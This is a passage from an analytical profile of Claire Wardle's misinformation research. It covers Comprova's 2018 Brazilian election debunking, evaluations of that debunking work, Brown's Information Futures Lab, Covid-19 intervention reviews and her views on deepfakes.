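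Comprova's hardest debunk began on Friday 5 October, two days before the first round of voting. An editor posted a message they had received through two WhatsApp groups. It linked to a YouTube video in which Hugo Cesar Hoeschl, a former government attorney, said studies had found a 73.14% probability of fraud in the 2014 presidential election. By early afternoon the video had more than 400,000 views. Comprova opened a shared document, and journalists from four newsrooms took on the debunk.

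Hoeschl relied on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Auditors use departures from this pattern to find accounts that may be invented. But honest vote counts need not follow it, partly because polling stations tend to have similar numbers of voters, so their totals may not vary enough for the pattern to appear.

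None of the reporters knew this at the start. They divided up the work, which included finding Hoeschl's studies, investigating his backers and interviewing statisticians. The electoral court issued a statement that evening defending the machines, but one reporter noted that it did not answer all of Hoeschl's claims. The next day a fact-checking service owned by the media group Globo labelled the video fake, relying mainly on that statement. Comprova kept working and did not finish by election day.

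The reporters consulted six experts and the Organization of American States, which rejected the use of Benford's law to audit elections. They traced the 73.14% figure to an 11-page report that Hoeschl had co-written, and found no independent study that mentioned it. Hoeschl had also said that the machines could not be audited, but the party that lost in 2014 had audited that year's results. He conceded to Comprova that the method "is not absolute".

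By Wednesday 10 October the shared document had reached 30 pages. Other newsrooms reviewed the final text that evening, and most of the comments that Dias and colleagues reproduce are about typing errors and the spelling of Hoeschl's name. Eleven newsrooms added their logos, and Comprova published at 7:54 p.m. By then people had watched the video more than two million times. Comprova rated it misleading and unsupported by evidence.

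Comprova's editor was sure that the debunk had turned "a giant wave" into "a ripple", but the evidence for this is poor. Six days later Hoeschl released a second video claiming a 77.68% probability of fraud in the first round, and Comprova was still debunking voting-machine rumours at the end of the month. Interest in fraud may have faded afterwards because Bolsonaro, whose supporters had made most of the accusations, won. The case is better evidence that newsrooms can produce a stronger report by working together, since few would have assigned four reporters to one video in election week. It also shows that such a report can take a lot of time.

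### What the tip line collected

Comprova's audience sent it 105,078 WhatsApp messages, according to Burgos in *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*. These were requests for checks, many of them about the same item. People forwarded one picture 862 times, for example. The evaluation's summary is wrong that the public sent "more than 250,000 pieces of misinformation" through WhatsApp. Burgos counts 242,124 messages sent or received, including Comprova's own greetings and replies.

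Comprova confirmed far fewer falsehoods, rating 135 claims false or misleading and nine true. Its other two reports were background articles about the project. The remaining messages may have included a lot of misinformation, but nobody checked them all.

The messages give a rare view of what was circulating on WhatsApp. Most of the images were real pictures with partisan captions, and the most frequently forwarded items came from Bolsonaro supporters who feared electoral fraud. But the senders had to know about Comprova and be doubtful enough to ask, so they may have seen different material from other users. Pablo Ortellado, a public policy professor who was monitoring 350 WhatsApp groups, told CJR there were too many groups for Comprova to cover. He was still optimistic because its partners, unlike the people inventing the stories, could broadcast their corrections.

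### Did the debunks change anyone's mind?

The Brazilian evaluation was larger than the French one but no more independent. Wardle co-wrote it. Her co-author Angela Pimenta, who wrote the chapter on journalists, acknowledged that she had helped build the coalition and that interviewees might have been reluctant to criticise it in front of her. The evaluation drew on 42 interviews with 26 participants, some at the start of the project and some just after it ended, whereas the French researchers had interviewed people only afterwards. As in France, most journalists reported better skills and stricter standards. One reporter, worn down by hostile comments from readers, did not want to join another such project.

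In a survey of 715 audience members, 79.6% completely or partly agreed that Comprova was trustworthy. Respondents chose to take part after seeing a link from Comprova or one of its partners, although the summary describes the survey as representative of Brazilian internet users. The summary also says that 70.1% considered Comprova ideologically neutral, but in the detailed results 31.9% agreed that it was biased and only 29.7% disagreed.

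The experiment is more informative. In the months after the election, 511 Brazilian adults from online panels each watched one of two videos and then read Comprova's report on it. They rated the video's central claim before watching, after watching and after reading the report, on a scale from 1 (completely false) to 11 (completely true).

| Video | Comprova's finding | Belief after video | Belief after report | Change |
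|---|---|---|---|---|
| News clips about court rulings against Bolsonaro for offensive comments | True | 6.82 | 7.24 | +0.42 |
| A supposed pro-Bolsonaro demonstration in Jerusalem | False | 6.81 | 5.50 | −1.31 |

Both changes were statistically significant. The debunk moved the average only from slight belief to slight disbelief, but that is a useful effect for one short article. Dias and colleagues warn that participants may have changed their ratings because they thought they were supposed to. The experiment also measured belief immediately after reading, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted. A further analysis gives changes of +0.21 and −1.80 for a smaller group. According to the text, these people had not seen an earlier correction, but according to the table they had, so the analysis is hard to use.

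The two evaluations appear to disagree about the logos. French readers said that the alliance of many outlets increased their trust, while the Brazilian summary reports no evidence that the number of logos affected belief or Comprova's credibility. The Brazilian result came from an experiment, which is normally better evidence than asking enthusiasts why they like a project. But the Brazilian report gives no figures for this result and does not explain how the logos were varied, so a small effect remains possible. Readers might also value an alliance without caring how many of its members signed a particular report.

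In 2017 Wardle told Nieman Lab that the logos might reinforce the idea that the media were "one big plot". Two years later she wrote that the evaluation showed "the CrossCheck model does work". The two sets of interviews reasonably support that claim for journalists. The benefit of collaboration to audiences remains unproven, because the experiment showed that a Comprova report could briefly shift belief but did not compare Comprova with a single newsroom publishing the same debunk.

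### After the 2018 election

In the evaluation, Wardle repeated her objection to projects that ended with the election. Comprova became permanent under Abraji, and First Draft's Sydney team remained based at a university until the end of 2022.

Comprova still had 42 member newsrooms in October 2026, according to Projeto Comprova (2026). It has its own budget within Abraji, and representatives of Abraji and the newsrooms make its institutional decisions together. For that month's presidential election, it ran special shifts during the final television debate and the voting weekend. It also offered journalists across Brazil free help with suspicious material, including audio and video that might be AI-generated. Its sponsors included ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice technology.

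Rumours about voting machines persisted. On 9 October Comprova published a check of a claim that officials in the city of Maringá had handed over the machines' storage media in an open room, and found that the officials had followed the rules. Projeto Comprova's *Entrega de mídias de urnas em sala aberta segue protocolo* (2026) carries the logos of the three newsrooms that investigated the claim.

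## Research and teaching at Brown and Cornell since 2022

### From elections to vaccines

In its election projects, First Draft checked whether particular claims were true. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Wardle found that many people were arguing about something that fact-checking could not settle.

In November 2020 her team published a study of 20 million Instagram, Twitter and Facebook posts that included conversations about Covid-19 vaccines. In her 2023 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, she recalled that the team had set out to learn how people were talking about the vaccines, not to collect misinformation. It sorted the posts into a few recurring narratives, and the most frequent on all three platforms was about liberty and freedom. People more often discussed whether anyone would force them to get vaccinated, or to carry proof of it, than whether the vaccines were safe.

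Wardle argued that agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could engage with only one narrative, about whether vaccines were safe, effective and necessary. Debunking is of little use with someone who accepts that a vaccine works but objects to being forced to take it. But the study counted what people posted, which is weak evidence of what most people thought or why some refused a vaccine.

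Wardle's CV lists consultancies in 2021 and 2022 for the CDC's Vaccine Insights Unit and the Office of the Surgeon General. According to the Thouron Award, she worked on the Surgeon General's 2021 report on health misinformation. She also co-chaired a World Health Organization conference that year on managing "infodemics", the excess of true and false information that accompanies an outbreak.

Her CV dates her professorship at Brown's School of Public Health from January 2022. The Thouron Award gives 2021, and *Rx for "Information Disorder"* (Miskell, 2023), an article for Brown's alumni magazine, gives late 2021. She was still teaching a course at the University of Pennsylvania that autumn, so she may have accepted the job some time before it began. She told Miskell that Americans saw information disorder as mainly political, but that "globally, health and science have always been the biggest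 victims". In her view, where people get their news affects their health, much as smoking and drinking do.

### The Information Futures Lab

Wardle ran the Information Futures Lab with Stefanie Friedhoff, a former journalist who had helped lead the Nieman Foundation for Journalism at Harvard. They planned to study the harm misinformation does, outdated ways of communicating, and "data deficits", where people look for information and find little that is reliable. They then planned to design and test remedies with people working in the field. Wardle complained in *School of Public Health launches new lab to combat misinformation, data deficits* (Brown University School of Public Health) that health workers, librarians and community groups tried creative ideas every day but too often nobody evaluated them, and that academic research often had little connection with their work.

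The lab's fellowships gave such people time, money and research partners to test an idea. Mark Scott, *Politico*'s chief technology correspondent, was the first visiting fellow. A later fellow, Evelyn Pérez-Verdia, runs a consultancy that works with Spanish-speaking communities in South Florida, and surveyed information needs in the state with the lab. At a panel covered in The Brown Daily Herald's *Experts discuss misinformation, artificial intelligence, grassroots solutions at panel*, she said that language and cultural barriers made immigrants more vulnerable to misinformation, and that accessible information reduced that vulnerability.

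One early project was in Houston, Texas, where a network of community organisations called Houston in Action wanted to know what was keeping people of colour from getting vaccinated. At its listening sessions, people talked about insecure work, food and housing, and about stories that the vaccines caused infertility or contained microchips. One participant said, "I saw the chip on the news." Houston in Action then worked with members of the lab to increase vaccination. The lab's directors favoured what Friedhoff called a "dialogue model", in which health workers start from people's own questions and help local leaders answer them. The directors rejected the older assumption that people will change their behaviour once an authority gives them the facts.

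The Brown University School of Public Health reported no vaccination figures for Houston and did not describe what the partners changed after the sessions. It linked the work of community organisations to rising vaccination among Black Americans nationally, but they were only one of many influences. The Houston sessions are a good example of finding out what worries people, but without the kind of evaluation Wardle had said was missing, they do not show that acting on those worries led more people to get vaccinated.

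### A text-message course in Kenya

A trial in Kenya provided much better evidence. Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford University, and her colleagues worked with First Draft to develop a text-message course on misinformation, as Athey recorded in *Inoculation against misinformation* (2022). "Inoculation" here means teaching people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it.

People may share a falsehood because they fail to recognise it, or because strong feelings make them share it without thinking. In *Emotion- versus Reasoning-Based Drivers of Misinformation Sharing*, Athey, Cersosimo and colleagues (2022) tested a five-day course for each problem. The "Reasoning" course covered misleading arguments, the "Emotions" course covered posts that play on feelings, and a "Combo" course covered both. About 9,000 people took part, and the researchers asked them before and after the course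 which posts they intended to share.

On average, the courses reduced intended sharing of misinformation by 28% compared with no course. The Emotions course worked better than the others, including the Combo course, so teaching more techniques in the same five days did not help. About two months later, 88% of the overall effect remained.

The size of the trial and the follow-up make this unusually strong evidence for a cheap course. But people who have just taken lessons on misinformation can guess which answers the researchers want, and what they say they would share may differ from what they do share. Wardle presented the course at two conferences in 2022 and Brown attributed the trial to the lab, but the Stanford paper does not list her as an author.

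### The review of Covid-19 interventions

The lab also reviewed other people's experiments. Friedhoff told Federal News Network's *What can be done in the public-health sector to combat misinformation?* that the team had hoped to write an evidence-based playbook for people dealing with health misinformation. The team looked for studies in English, published between 1 January 2020 and 24 February 2023, that had tested a response to Covid-19 misinformation on real participants rather than only modelling its effects. It accepted preprints, conference papers and reports as well as journal articles. Smith, Chen and colleagues (2023), with Wardle and Friedhoff among their co-authors, analysed the resulting 50 papers, which covered 119 interventions, in *A Systematic Review Of COVID-19 Misinformation Interventions*.

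The table gives the main results, as reported in CIDRAP's *Organized efforts to debunk COVID untruths helped, but more work needed*. An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true before they share it. In a user correction, one member of the public corrects another.

| Intervention | What researchers measured | Share that showed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Debunks | Beliefs and judgements of accuracy | 84% of 19 |
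| Warning labels | Beliefs and judgements of accuracy | 67% |
| Combined interventions | Beliefs and judgements of accuracy | 60% |
| Accuracy prompts | Quality of sharing | 83% (15 of 18) |
| User corrections | Quality of sharing | 36% (4 of 11) |

The result for debunks is encouraging for the kind of work First Draft had promoted. But in these percentages, a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. The studies also used 47 different outcome measures, which made most of them hard to compare. Smith and colleagues concluded that several methods had support but that the variation between studies weakened the evidence.

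"Passive" inoculation, which tells people about misinformation in advance, was the most commonly tested method and had little effect on beliefs. This is consistent with the Kenyan result, because Athey and colleagues measured sharing, and people can become more careful about what they share without changing their minds about it. A five-day course also requires more effort from people than a brief warning.

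*50 papers published, 119 interventions tested, but little consensus* (2023), an announcement from Brown University School of Public Health, reports that only 18% of the research measured health-related outcomes such as willingness to get vaccinated or wear a mask. The announcement applies this figure once to the studies and once to the interventions. Just 6% of the studies showed participants any video, 14% followed outcomes over time, and 28% of the interventions were tested on people outside the United States. Only 9% of the interventions addressed conspiracy theories about the vaccines, and even fewer addressed liberty and freedom, the narrative Wardle's team had found to be the most common in 2020.

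Wardle attributed some of this to the field's origins in concern about elections, which meant that many of its leading researchers were political scientists. Researchers the lab later interviewed knew about the problems but blamed academic incentives, funding and poor access to data.

Later reviewers had similar difficulties. Dickinson, Makowski and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, reviewed 35 studies and reported that the interventions and measures of success varied widely. In May 2026 the Usher Institute (2026) published a summary for government of the evidence on false and misleading information, with a reference list of 228 review studies.

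### The case against judging single posts

In the 2023 essay in which she gave up her three-part framework, Wardle also criticised researchers and platforms for treating posts as separate "atoms" to check, label or remove. She compared posts to drops of water on stone, which do no harm singly but cut a groove over years. People who repeatedly see posts "just asking questions" about a health agency may lose trust in it even if every post is accurate.

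She thought the way research was organised made this hard to see. Academics get money to study health, elections or climate change, though the same person may post about all three. Funders concentrate on scheduled events such as elections, but people who want to manipulate others can use a celebrity trial or the World Cup just as effectively.

She wanted research that crossed subjects and borders, officials who had learned to listen to the public's questions, and funders who would support local projects. These remedies had little to do with removing posts. One project she cited trains barbers and salon owners to listen to customers' health concerns and direct them to care. Another, El Tímpano, is a news site for Spanish speakers in Oakland, California. Its founder began by asking what information people needed.

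This considerably revised her earlier work. CrossCheck picked out single claims, and her seven types sorted single items. The essay still recommends teaching people to trace a claim to its source, but she no longer treated verification as the main response.

A serious objection is that narratives are much harder to measure than posts. Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, argue that researchers need more comprehensive concepts, and connect accurate measurement of the problem's scale with a definition that others can compare. Two researchers can label the same thousand posts and check how often they agree, but they will find it harder to agree on where a narrative begins or which accurate posts belong to it. The essay uses the image of water on stone but doesn't test whether narratives influence people more than single posts do.

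The lab's own review strengthens this objection. Months after Wardle urged researchers to look beyond "tidy typologies", she and her co-authors called for a typology of health misinformation and for agreed outcome measures. The two positions are compatible if the new typology sorts posts by subject, as the 2020 vaccine study did, and leaves out posters' intentions. But researchers would still have to classify posts before comparing results.

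A physician at Weill Cornell Medicine, writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Clean Up Our Information Environments*, agreed with most of Wardle's essay but thought it unclear where to draw the line with narratives. This matters more once accurate posts count as part of the problem. Wardle's remedies avoid some of the danger because listening to people does not restrict what they can say. The physician also doubted that academics would follow her advice, since quick, cheap studies of small changes to a message are easier to publish.

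### The dispute over misinformation research

The essay appeared as misinformation research was becoming a political target in the United States. *The Struggle to Study Online Misinformation* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2023) cited a *Washington Post* report that public and private institutions were changing their research programmes under political pressure, and quoted Wardle's essay in making the case for more research. *Misinformed about misinformation*, a 2024 commentary, describes attacks on researchers, journalists and universities for covering the subject at all. It adds that some politicians and commentators dismiss misinformation as a concept their opponents invented, while others blame it for everything.

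The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more substantial criticism. *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* argues that people use "misinformation" for claims that someone considers misleading but that are not objectively false. It includes "malinformation" among the related terms that now surround nearly every public issue. It also argues that misinformation makes up a fairly small share of online content and circulates mainly among people already inclined to believe it.

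Wardle had conceded part of this when she called her own terms too simple. She and Cato differ over what to count when measuring the size of the problem. If accurate posts can add up to a false story, as she believes, counting only false posts will understate the problem. But her wider definition depends more on researchers' judgement, which Cato distrusts.

### Deepfakes, labels and generative AI

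Wardle began working on AI well before ChatGPT was released. In 2019 the *New York Times* published her opinion piece on deepfakes, "This video might not be real", and made her look like the singer Adele to demonstrate the technology. That year she joined the AI and media steering committee of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups.

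In 2021 she published two studies with Emily Saltz, Claire Leibowicz and others on how people respond when platforms act against misinformation. In one, they used interviews and diaries to learn how people encountered misleading images and the labels attached to them on different platforms. The other's title describes such interventions as "common, divisive, and poorly understood". These studies are a useful check on the later Health Affairs figures, because a label that improves people's judgement in an experiment may still divide users on a real platform.

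By March 2024 cheap AI tools had made deepfakes an election issue. In PBS's *How AI-Generated Content Is Impacting Elections* (2024), an interviewer showed Wardle AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump with Black voters and asked what harm they did, given that he had real Black supporters. She replied that someone could have made similar pictures with ordinary editing software. She said the harm was that people would lose an accurate record of what had happened if they stopped caring whether such pictures were real. She wanted clear labels, but thought the technology was a smaller problem than the media attention hoaxers hoped to attract.

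She was more worried about audio. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters had received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Wardle said people were worse at judging voices than pictures, and that a clone of a local faith leader's voice might be especially dangerous in an election. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights group Witness, pointed out in the same interview that there was no audio equivalent of reverse image search, one of the most useful checks in Wardle's verification training.

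OpenAI had recently unveiled a tool that could turn a sentence into a minute of video. Wardle found it "astonishing" that a company could launch such a product without strong safeguards, and compared it to putting a very fast car on a road with no rules. She wanted markings embedded in the file because people could edit out a simple watermark. She also complained that the United States had no regulatory framework for these tools.

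### Cornell

Wardle taught a course called New Media and Society at Cornell in spring 2022, just after her Brown appointment began. She returned in December 2023 to give the keynote at a symposium on freedom of expression and disinformation. In summer 2024 she joined Cornell as an associate professor, which the Thouron Award described as a return to her academic roots in communication. Brown lists her as an adjunct professor of the practice, but its profile still describes her as the lab's co-director, so the profile may be out of date.

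Her last courses and lectures at Brown suggest which interests she took with her. In spring 2024 she taught Effective Communication in a Networked Information Ecosystem, and she gave several talks titled "Do Your Own Research", the slogan of people like Lynda. She also still used some of her older vocabulary. Her CV from that spring lists a forthcoming paper for the UN's peacekeeping department on how hate speech overlaps with misinformation and disinformation.

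As a Cornell professor, she discussed the history of disinformation research and the challenges of new technology on the podcast Unchecked. The episode is undated, but its notes link to coverage of President Trump's takeover of policing in Washington in August 2025 and to a journalist's "interview" with an AI version of a Parkland school shooting victim.

On 10 March 2026 Wardle appeared on Cornell University's *Research Matters* to explain why misleading and emotionally charged content spreads faster than facts, and to discuss possible solutions, including community-based trust networks and new models of journalism. She recalled that the BBC had faced perhaps three hoaxes a year when she began her research there. Now, she said with obvious exaggeration, it was "three times a second", and AI had put the problem "on steroids". She argued that much of the problem came from ordinary people who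 kept pressing the share button, and not only from technology or professional liars, who she said were relatively few.
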